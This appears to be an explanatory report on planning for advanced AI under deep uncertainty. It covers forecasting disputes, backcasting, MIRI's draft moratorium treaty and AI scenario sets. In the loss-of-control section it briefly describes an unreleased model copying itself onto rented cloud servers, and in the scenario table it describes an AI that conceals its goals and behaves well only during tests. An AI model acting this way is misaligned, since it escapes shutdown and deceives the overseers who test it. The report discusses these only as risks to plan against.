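# Planning for Advanced AI under Deep Uncertainty: Backcasting, Red-Teaming and Strategy Testing

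## What deep uncertainty is and why it matters for AI planning

Planning under deep uncertainty means setting goals and choosing actions when nobody can confidently predict how a technology or its politics will develop. Its methods come mostly from defence, energy policy and water management. Researchers have recently begun to apply them to advanced AI, where some possible harms are global and experts disagree about much of what a planner would want to know.

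Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. This standard definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation.

Deep uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for the part of the unknown that people can calculate. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), a textbook for the field, gives choosing a supermarket queue as a case where the odds are good enough to use. A shopper has stood in hundreds of queues and can guess the wait from the length of the line, and most other shoppers would guess about the same. One of the book's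 examples of deep uncertainty is choosing a profession. A twenty-year-old does not know what the job will look like in thirty years, has no sound way to estimate the odds, and cannot be sure what will seem worth having at fifty. Watching more queues would improve the shopper's guess much more than reading more career statistics would improve the twenty-year-old's.

According to the DMDU Society's *Managing deep uncertainty* (DMDU is the research field of decision making under deep uncertainty), people facing deep uncertainty can still list plausible futures, but they cannot rank them by likelihood or importance. A scenario is a description of one such future, which planners use to test choices rather than to make predictions.

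### Two ways to plan

Most official planning follows a pattern that researchers call predict-then-act. Officials list threats, estimate each one's likelihood and potential damage, rank them, and prepare for the ones at the top. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), governments are mostly preparing for AI this way. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for instance, leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead and those that assessors put below a 1-in-100,000-year likelihood. A severe and unfamiliar AI risk could drop off the list on either ground before anyone had discussed what to do about it.

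Predict-then-act works well and takes little effort where the past is a good guide, as in scheduling rubbish collection. But when the forecast is wrong, the whole plan suffers, because everything else in it depends on the forecast. Most forecasters of traffic through the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. Britain's pandemic preparations, which officials had designed around influenza, had a similar problem when COVID-19 arrived.

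Relying on forecasts also creates a political problem, which the RAND researcher Robert Lempert describes in a chapter of the textbook. If a policy rests on a forecast, its opponents can attack the forecast instead of engaging with the policy, even when the policy is sounder than the forecast. For example, a discussion of AI safety rules can turn into an argument about when superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task) will arrive.

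In the alternative approach, monitor-and-adapt, planners begin with the actions open to them and look for the futures in which each would turn out badly. They prefer a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many different futures, and they decide beforehand what to monitor and what to adjust if conditions change. Lempert and colleagues ask which actions today would be consistent with long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. However, if the most likely future does arrive, a plan tailored to that future alone will usually do better than the robust one.

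The approach grew out of an argument about computer models. In the early 1980s RAND analysts were putting much effort into simulating combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British task force needed about two months to get there, and sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to use that time to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations existed to give "insight". The sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. Lempert, who tells the story, thinks the sceptics should have asked instead whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring.

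In 1993, Steven Bankes recast that debate as a distinction between two kinds of model. Some models gather the known facts and, once analysts have validated them, can stand in for the real world. Others only show what would follow from a given set of assumptions, so it makes sense to run them with thousands of different sets. The same year, RAND researchers published Assumption-Based Planning, which they had developed to help the US Army rethink its plans after the Cold War. Papers from 1996 onwards, and then the 2003 study, combined these ideas into robust decision making, which tests strategies against very large numbers of computed futures. Dutch researchers and flood planners developed related methods, the DMDU Society held workshops from 2013, and the textbook followed in 2019.

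Marchau and colleagues do not recommend these methods for every decision, because they take time and money. The methods are worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the planner has many options, and the system is too complex for experts to judge by intuition. Conventional analysis is enough when there are only two options and reasonable probability estimates are available.

### The catastrophic risks that AI plans address

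Catastrophic risk here means the chance of global harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Planners worry about it mainly in connection with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of how it is designed or when it arrives.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Shutting it down would require someone to notice, an agency to take charge, and a law that allows the shutdown. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worries about a slower version. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are not on track to align an AI that surpasses human researchers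 (to make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend). If a company then used that AI to design its successors, the fault could carry over into systems that people understand even less.

In cases of *misuse*, a human intends the harm. Mengesha and colleagues treat biological and cyber threats as separate classes because a government needs different people and powers to respond to an engineered pathogen than to an attack on its electricity grid.

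*Extreme concentration of power* could occur if a government, a company or a small group inside either used its control of the most capable AI systems to escape the checks that normally bind it. This would require neither a malfunction nor an outside attacker. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI that does their work might not refuse.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Moving all frontier development into a single guarded project might make theft harder and supervision easier, but it would also give enormous power to whoever runs the project. Planners who agree on all the facts about such a project could still disagree about whether to build it.

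### Why AI fits the definition

People disagree about what drives AI progress and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the view that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects arrived only as fast as people and institutions could absorb them. They contrast this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and each advance speeds up the next, and they explain why a middle ground between the two is hard to find. Because the two sides disagree about causes, averaging their dates would not produce a sensible compromise.

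People also disagree about the odds, and recent attempts to state them have gone badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, including some of his own. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

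| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd, more bullish than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
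| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

The table overstates the number of separate mistakes. Todd traces many of his own misses to a single question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He had predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

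Todd made several of these forecasts as a member of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the panel's median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. They also set a high bar for AGI, which must be a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. For a nearer milestone, 80% success at eight-hour software tasks, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

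In autumn 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues are among the most bullish forecasters, but less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI as large as the one they now infer. In response, they forecast that an AI would surpass all human AI researchers at some point in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and put a 35–65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel's median expert gave 2050 for a similar milestone.

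The gap is more than twenty years, and the panel is not obviously wrong. Test scores have exceeded forecasts but effects on the wider economy have not, so someone who thinks the economy is the better guide can look at 2026 and still expect a distant date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The dates also shift quickly. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026,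 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

People also disagree because their values differ. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but draw different conclusions, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

### The case for rough probabilities

Many forecasters would argue that a rough probability is better than none. A government that spends ten times as much on cyber defence as on preventing loss of control of AI has implicitly judged the odds or the stakes, and if it writes that judgement down as a number, others can check and correct it. Climate researchers have had the same dispute for years. Some hold that nobody can derive reliable probabilities for future climates, while others answer that if experts don't give any, people who know less will supply their own.

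Some AI forecasts have been more accurate than the ones Todd focuses on. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was again too low, by 20 percentage points. Sarma and colleagues are doubtful about AGI dates, but they think trends in computing power and investment have predictive value.

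This is a good defence of forecasting test scores a year ahead, but a weaker one of estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no series of past catastrophes to check forecasters against. People also tend to claim more precision than they have. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the right answer, whatever it was.

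Planners who don't fully trust forecasts can still use them, by first working out which probabilities their decision depends on. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts set a standard, a 95% chance of meeting the city's full demand for water in any given year, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. They then needed climate scientists only to judge whether the future climate was likely to fall within those combinations. AI planners can do the same. If a safety measure takes three years to build, they need to estimate the chance of having less than three years. A rough estimate may be good enough to act on, and probabilities for every year to 2100 would add very little.

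### What a plan contains

A plan under deep uncertainty needs a goal, a set of actions, the assumptions those actions depend on, and the conditions under which the planners will revise it. Helgeson gives an example from Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. The goal was to keep or increase the airport's share of European air traffic while limiting noise and pollution. The actions included changing how existing runways were used, starting early work on a new one, and insulating homes that were certain to get more noise. One assumption was that the national airline, KLM, would keep its main hub in Amsterdam, so the airport would also try to attract other carriers in case KLM left. If emissions from the aircraft using Schiphol rose by more than 10%, the plan would be revised to charge higher landing fees for the dirtier planes.

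Plans for AI have tended to cover goals and actions more fully than other elements, such as the conditions for revising the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that anyone whose plan assumes AGI is far off should revisit it once AI systems can finish software projects of several weeks on their own, or once they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

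## Backcasting: working backwards from a goal

Backcasting means describing a desired future, then working backwards to the steps that would lead to it from the present. Students often plan this way. KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* gives the example of a student who plans a research paper by starting from the due date, then working out when the first draft has to be ready, when the research has to be complete, and so on back to today.

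Governments have used the same reasoning for problems that take decades to solve. Backcasting starts with a chosen future and works out what would have to happen to reach it, rather than projecting present trends forward as forecasting does. The method suits people who distrust forecasts, provided they can specify the future they want.

### Origins in energy policy

In the 1970s, energy forecasters mostly extended past trends. These pointed to rapidly growing consumption, so the forecasters planned for large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to supply it. In 1976 the American physicist Amory Lovins proposed that governments instead describe a desirable energy future and work back to the policies it required. He assumed that future demand depends mainly on the policies governments choose now, so a government that forecasts demand is partly guessing at its own decisions. Lovins called his method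 "backwards-looking analysis". He favoured a "soft energy path", on which a society uses much less energy and gets it from renewable sources.

John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, gave the method its present name in *Energy backcasting* (1982). *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) traces how Robinson turned Lovins's idea into a procedure. The analyst models the whole economy in the final year, estimates how much energy it would use, and works back to the policies that would lead there. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson extended the method to environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

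Robinson wanted analysts to work out several futures and compare their feasibility and side effects. He did not intend the results as blueprints. Analysts can also start from a future nobody wants and work backwards to find what would prevent it.

The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg later described backcasting as suited to problems that are complex and persistent, that present trends help cause, that markets will not fix, and that allow enough time for slow alternatives to develop. Advanced AI arguably meets all of these conditions except the last. If AI surpasses human researchers within a few years, planners will not have decades to develop alternatives.

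### The steps

Practitioners divide the method into different steps (Robinson's 1990 version has six), but the core reasoning is the same. Novel Protein Foods, a Dutch project from the 1990s, is a good example because it had a definite goal. According to lecture slides from TU Delft (2007), it aimed for new protein foods to replace 40% of meat by 2040. The intermediate steps below are illustrative.

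1. State the goal as conditions that someone could check. "Sustainable food" would not do, because people could argue forever about whether the country had achieved it. A 40% share by 2040 is something a statistician can measure.
2. Describe the end state in enough detail to find contradictions. If people eat 40% less meat, what do livestock farmers do for a living, and where does the new protein come from?
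3. Ask what must be true just before the end state. Shops would already have to sell products that ordinary meat-eaters buy more than once, at a price close to that of meat.
4. Repeat the question until the answer is something people can do now. Cheap products need factories, factories need investors, and investors need evidence that somebody can make plant protein with an acceptable taste and texture. That last step is research, and the project involved 30 researchers and nine institutes.
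5. Check each step for feasibility, whether physical, economic or political. If a step fails, look for another route, and if there is none, change the goal.

In the third and fourth steps, a planner can easily end up listing conditions that are helpful but not necessary. To test whether a condition is necessary, the planner can imagine that it never comes about and ask whether the goal could still be achieved.

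Two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, recommend starting with an ordinary forecast and backcasting only if that forecast falls short of the goal. In the last step, they use forecasting models again to estimate how much each measure would achieve.

### Theories of victory for AI

Some AI governance researchers apply this reasoning by developing a *theory of victory*, a term borrowed from warfare. It describes a stable end state in which catastrophic AI risk is very low, together with a strategy for reaching it. Planners can then work towards one goal instead of trying to avoid many separate dangers, where reducing one may make another worse. Advocates compare this to chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise every trap.

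The end state has to keep the risk low for centuries and leave people free to change their minds about AI later. Nuclear deterrence would fail this test because it works only while the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally. The strategy for reaching the end state has to be plausible, so it can't depend on persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. It also has to include actions somebody can take, which rules out hoping that AI progress hits an unforeseen technical barrier. Because nobody knows how fast AI will progress or how hard it will be to control, the strategy may need branches that lead to different end states.

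Researchers have discussed three end states in particular.

Under a *moratorium*, countries agree not to develop AI beyond some threshold, but they keep the AI they already have and can lift the ban if safeguards improve. The main objection is that a ban is hard to enforce against governments and companies that would gain a lot by breaking it. Enforcement also gets harder with time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so a ban that begins with data centres might eventually have to cover home computers. Nuclear arms control is a mixed precedent. It has mostly kept nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries, but it has done less to make the existing nuclear powers disarm.

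*A single controlled authority* would use advanced AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. Bertrand Russell suggested something similar in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He thought it could use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on every country that would not join it in a close alliance. Such an authority might solve the enforcement problem, but somebody would first have to build the sort of system that might escape human control. Even if the system obeyed, people might never be able to undo a mistake in its design or in the choice of who commands it.

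The third end state is one in which *defensive technology outpaces offence*. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, named this strategy "defensive acceleration". Governments would fund and reward protective uses of AI, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that defence stayed permanently ahead of attack. This would restrict people least, but private companies have no particular reason to favour defence, and it is often unclear beforehand which side a technology will help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that even if defence eventually wins, it could come too late, because AI might become able to attack critical computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them all.

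A planner who cannot choose between these end states can favour actions that would help achieve several of them, such as strengthening the organisations that govern AI. Other actions help achieve one but make another harder to reach. For example, putting a single project far ahead of its rivals would help create a controlling authority but might ruin the trust that a moratorium needs.

### How low the risk has to be

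"Very low risk" is not yet a condition anyone could check. People sometimes argue that the risk must be negligible, because any larger risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it lasts long enough. But that depends on whether the risk falls over time.

If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of getting through 100 years without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The risk over the century is therefore about 63%. Over 300 years it is about 95%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods.

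Now suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% but shrinks by 5% of itself each year, to 0.95%, then about 0.90%, and so on. Over all future years, these risks add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 20%. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is slightly lower, about 18%, because the sum counts the risk in later years even if a catastrophe has already happened.

The total risk depends heavily on how fast the annual risk declines. If the annual risk fell by only 1% of its current level each year, the eventual total would be about 63%, the same as for a century of constant risk. Even with the faster decline that gives a total of 18%, about half of that risk falls within the first 13 years, so a plan that reduces risk only in the long run would come too late to prevent much of it.

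Nobody has measured the yearly risk from AI, so these numbers are only illustrations. But they suggest that the goal should be an end state in which something keeps reducing the risk, even if the risk is not zero at the start. Under a moratorium that becomes harder to police every year, the risk would rise instead.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their November 2025 draft develops one theory of victory, the moratorium, into the full text of an example treaty. They do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, and offer it as an end goal for AI governance.

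The goal is that nobody builds superintelligence until people can do so safely, which might take decades. Working backwards from it produces a chain of requirements:

| What must be true | What that requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody is training AI that leads towards superintelligence | A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and compulsory approval and monitoring of runs above 10²² |
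| Countries can check that others are obeying | Inspectors who know where the chips are, and a rule that any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a monitored facility |
| The limits still work as algorithms improve | Restrictions on research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the checks |
| No other country builds it instead | A coalition led by the United States and China, which uses export controls and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a rogue project |
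| The United States and China agree to lead | Leaders who take the risk seriously, and earlier, cheaper steps that build trust |

The restrictions on research are the most surprising item, and they show what backcasting can add. MIRI's researchers say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they could not find a way to reach the goal without them. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Because the draft's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, a little over four years of algorithmic progress at that rate would let a developer use an unmonitored training run to match what required a run at the prohibited threshold when the treaty began. Delaying the treaty also matters, because by the time it began, a model trained at the upper threshold would be more capable than one trained at the same scale in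 2025.

The coalition has to be so wide for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

The draft is less exact about how the moratorium would end, and MIRI's researchers leave the details open. Conditions for lifting it might include a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments could argue for a long time about whether experts agree, whereas an inspector could check a limit of 16 chips by counting them.

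The earliest requirement was not met as of mid-2025 because, in their judgement, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop AI development. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stronger ones as political support grows, as countries have done with arms control.

### Multiplying the steps

A plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each of its steps is likely to, and people tend to miss this. Suppose a plan has five necessary steps, and each has an 80% chance of success if the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each step would need a chance of nearly 96%.

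If one step has a backup route that is independent of the first and also has an 80% chance of working, the step fails only when both routes fail, which happens 4% of the time (20% of 20%). The step's chance of success rises to 96%, and the plan's rises from 33% to 39%. Backups at all five steps would raise the plan's chance to 82%.

A backup helps most at the weakest step. If one of the five steps has a 40% chance of success and the others have 80% each, the plan has about a 16% chance. Adding a second, independent route with a 40% chance of working at the weakest step raises that to about 26%. Adding a backup with an 80% chance at one of the stronger steps raises it only to about 20%.

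All of these sums assume independence. MIRI's draft has many ways to find hidden chips, including supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Some of these could work even if others failed, but they would all fail if governments lost interest in enforcing the treaty. Any agreement would also need both the US and Chinese governments. Another method of detecting data centres would therefore improve the plan's chances less than another way of persuading either government.

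### Does backcasting work?

The best long-term evidence comes from the Netherlands, where researchers have run dozens of backcasting projects with companies, officials and public interest groups since the early 1990s. Quist studied three of them five to ten years after they ended.

| Project | People involved | Organisations involved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel Protein Foods (alternatives to meat) | 100–150 | 50–60 | Considerable activity, including company spending on products |
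| Sustainable Household Nutrition | 40–50 | 20–30 | Very little |
| Multiple Sustainable Land-use (combining farming with nature, recreation and water management) | 100–150 | 50–60 | Considerable activity, including a regional programme and similar projects elsewhere |

All three projects had looked successful when they finished. Each had produced at least one vision of the future and an agenda for action, and the participants had changed how they thought about the problem. Apparently none of this was enough to get people to act later. In the two projects with lasting effects, participating organisations had contributed money and substantial staff time, whereas participants in the household project had only attended two workshops. Projects also benefited when senior people protected them and a champion kept promoting the vision.

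Even the successes stayed small. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) reflects this in its subtitle, "from vision to niche". Government budgets paid for most of the later activity, and there was no comparison group of projects planned in another way, so it is hard to say how much the backcasting contributed and how much came from the money and the sponsors. Quist had also worked on the meat and household projects himself, although he reports the household project as the disappointing one.

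Experiments on backward planning do have comparison groups, but their goals are much smaller. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) reports five studies in which about 300 students planned either forwards from the present or backwards from a goal. *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests* (Iasevoli, 2018) describes one experiment in which 53 American undergraduates put the same 15 study activities in order for a real exam. The backward planners said they would put in more effort. So did the backward planners among 60 students at a Chinese business school who planned for an imagined interview at their dream company.

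Exam results differed too, not only how hard students said they would work. Ünlü (2024) reports in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* that the two groups in a later study wanted similar grades, but the backward planners did significantly better in the exam. For simple goals, planning backwards did not increase motivation and made students feel more pressed for time.

*How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*, from Peking University HSBC Business School, reports that students produced very similar plans whether they worked backwards or forwards. Backward planners reported seeing the steps more clearly, but much of the benefit seems to have come from trying harder. That extra effort helps a student who has to carry out the plan alone, but is less helpful to a government whose plan depends on thousands of people who never took part in the exercise.

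Later results are mixed. Ünlü asked people to plan an event one month or six months away. Backward planners were more confident of success and felt less time pressure, especially with six months to go, but they did not find their plans any clearer, and forward planners found the task easier. In *Started from the future now we're here*, Boulton (2019) ran three studies in which students described an ideal future self and planned a path to it. Backward planning sometimes increased motivation for short-term visions but not for long-term ones. Of all these tests, the one using long-term visions is the most like backcasting and had the weakest results.

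Planning backwards may be more useful for estimating time. *Backward planning*, by Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, reports four experiments in which people who planned backwards predicted later finishing dates than others did. Their predictions for real projects were also more accurate, though they did not finish any sooner. A less optimistic estimate would help someone deciding whether a safety measure can be ready before a dangerous AI system.

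### Where backcasting fails

Backcasting cannot settle what people should want. Quist points out that Robinson's method does not specify who sets the goals. An energy ministry can set a target for its own country, but nobody has the authority to choose an end state for AI for the whole world. MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement would give up some benefits of more capable AI, end the American lead, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. A reader who cares more than they do about any of these drawbacks could agree that every step is necessary and feasible and still reject the plan. Backcasting from several rival goals at least makes the drawbacks of each easier to compare.

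People can also become too attached to one path. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests that backward planning motivates people partly because they start by assuming success, whereas planning forwards makes them think about what might go wrong. The extra confidence may help a student, but it could lead a government to neglect its backup plans. Quist found that the Dutch projects with a single vision were more likely to lead to action than those with several, but a plan with only one route fails as soon as any step does. One compromise is to agree on a single goal while keeping at least two routes open at the weakest step.

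The most serious difficulty in backcasting for AI is that many steps depend on other people's choices. In the Dutch land-use project, the vision included paying farmers to look after the landscape and manage water. European rules restricted such payments, especially to groups of farmers, and the participants could not change the rules. In MIRI's plan, the most important steps must be taken by two governments that do not trust each other, and showing that their cooperation is necessary does not make it more likely.

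Other people also react to the plan. A government that expects a moratorium might hurry to train a more powerful model before it begins, or hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues think large secret facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments might build them once they understood what superintelligence would mean for their security. If so, the growing concern that makes a treaty possible could also make it harder to verify. A planner who works backwards one condition at a time can easily miss such reactions, and is more likely to notice them when writing the plan out year by year, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

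## Scenario planning: building a set of contrasting futures

In scenario planning, planners describe several contrasting futures and check how each of their strategies would do in all of them. This helps when a plan depends on other people's choices, such as whether a rival government will cooperate, because planners can prepare for more than one outcome. It differs from scenario scrutiny, in which planners write out year by year how a single proposal succeeds.

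Most versions of the method follow roughly the same steps:

1. List everything uncertain that could affect the decision.
2. Keep the uncertainties that matter most and are hardest to predict. Important but predictable trends, such as an ageing population, go into every scenario as background.
3. Give each remaining uncertainty a few possible values, and combine them.
4. Discard the combinations that are inconsistent.
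5. Choose a handful of contrasting futures from the rest and write them up as stories.
6. Run every strategy through every story, then repair or drop the strategies that fail badly.

### The two-axis method

Herman Kahn wrote scenarios about nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s, but the oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and other Shell planners warned managers that oil-exporting countries might restrict supply and raise prices sharply, which happened in 1973. Much of the method's reputation still rests on this story, although one company's success with one shock is weak evidence that the method works.

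Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, later helped popularise a simpler version. Planners pick the two most important uncertainties, take two extremes of each, and combine them in a grid of four futures. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the questions of whether progress is gradual or becomes fast because AI automates research, and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

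People can remember four futures and argue about them in an afternoon. But the grid omits everything not on an axis. Neither of these two questions concerns how hard alignment is, which is the main issue for anyone worried about loss of control. The grid also works badly if the axes are closely linked. If capable AI nearly always spreads quickly, two of the four futures in a grid of capability against adoption are hard to believe.

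### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more factors. Planners give each factor a short list of values, generate every combination, and remove those whose values are inconsistent with each other.

The Centre for Future Generations used this method to build its scenarios. Three of its yes-or-no factors are enough to show how it works:

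- *Automated research*: AI agents can speed up AI research and development at least threefold.
- *Arms race*: the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage from AI.
- *Open models*: anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

Three factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures.

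| Future | Automated research | Arms race | Open models | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | No | No | No | Yes |

The think tank discarded any future that combined an arms race with no automated research. It reasoned that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority unless AI was accelerating its own development. Excluding this inconsistent pair removed futures 5 and 6, leaving six of the original eight.

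This is a judgement about plausibility, and a debatable one. Two governments might race towards automated research precisely because neither has it yet. Other combinations are closer to contradictions in terms. If an American developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the leading American developer cannot also be less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. (The think tank discards this pair too, but its explanation misstates its own definition of a narrow lead, an easy slip when every future is a string of ones and zeros.)

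The full exercise began with 25 factors. The team cut them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible, which gives 2⁹ = 512 futures. The arms-race rule alone removes 128 of these. The team didn't have to read all 512, because it looked for problems in pairs and triplets of factors, and nine factors form only 36 pairs. It then grouped the surviving futures into about ten storylines and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. In the first draft, an arms race led to acute conflict. After some feedback that a long, tense stand-off was also plausible, the team included both endings in the final version.

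The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, gives two examples. Hua and Belfield studied European competition law using five factors with 486 combinations, which was already too many, so they mostly examined the factors one at a time. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that those scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' predictions.

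Examining factors separately is easier but hides how they interact. For example, most people who worry about AI would rather have AGI in 20 years than in five, but if alignment turns out to be easy, they might want the benefits sooner.

### Running a strategy through the set

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five possible futures for officials to test policies against. It assumes no new action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies. For example, they could add a requirement that AI companies let a public body test their most advanced models before release. The results below for this example are illustrative.

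| World in 2030 | Conditions | How the testing rule might do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and defences contain most harms | Works, but has little harm to prevent |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but many countries produce leading models, including ones anyone can download | Misses models that foreign developers publish without asking |
| Augmented Growth | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and allies share safety standards | Works well, because allies can share test results |
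| Transformation Economy | AI is equally capable, but two American companies supply the leading systems | Depends on whether both companies want British customers enough to comply |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and conceals its goals | Could give false reassurance if the AI behaves well only during tests |

The rule is probably worth having, but it is not enough. Britain would also need defences against models it never had a chance to test, as in Open Frontier, and some protection that still works when a test is wrong, as in Take-Off. Officials who had considered only Augmented Growth might have missed both needs.

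Planners can also look for measures that help in every scenario. An earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), identifies three "low regret" areas: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and strengthening international collaboration. Collaboration may be hardest to achieve in the scenarios where it matters most. In Take-Off, for instance, developers neglect safety because of an arms race between the United States and China.

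### Four sets of AI scenarios

The British and European sets describe conditions a planner might face. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to AI. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, the institute behind the draft moratorium treaty. Convergence Analysis offers a method for building scenario sets rather than a finished set. It recommends choosing "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which AI policies are suitable.

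| Set | What varies | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | Five worlds in 2030, with brief outlooks to 2040 | New British policy; likelihoods |
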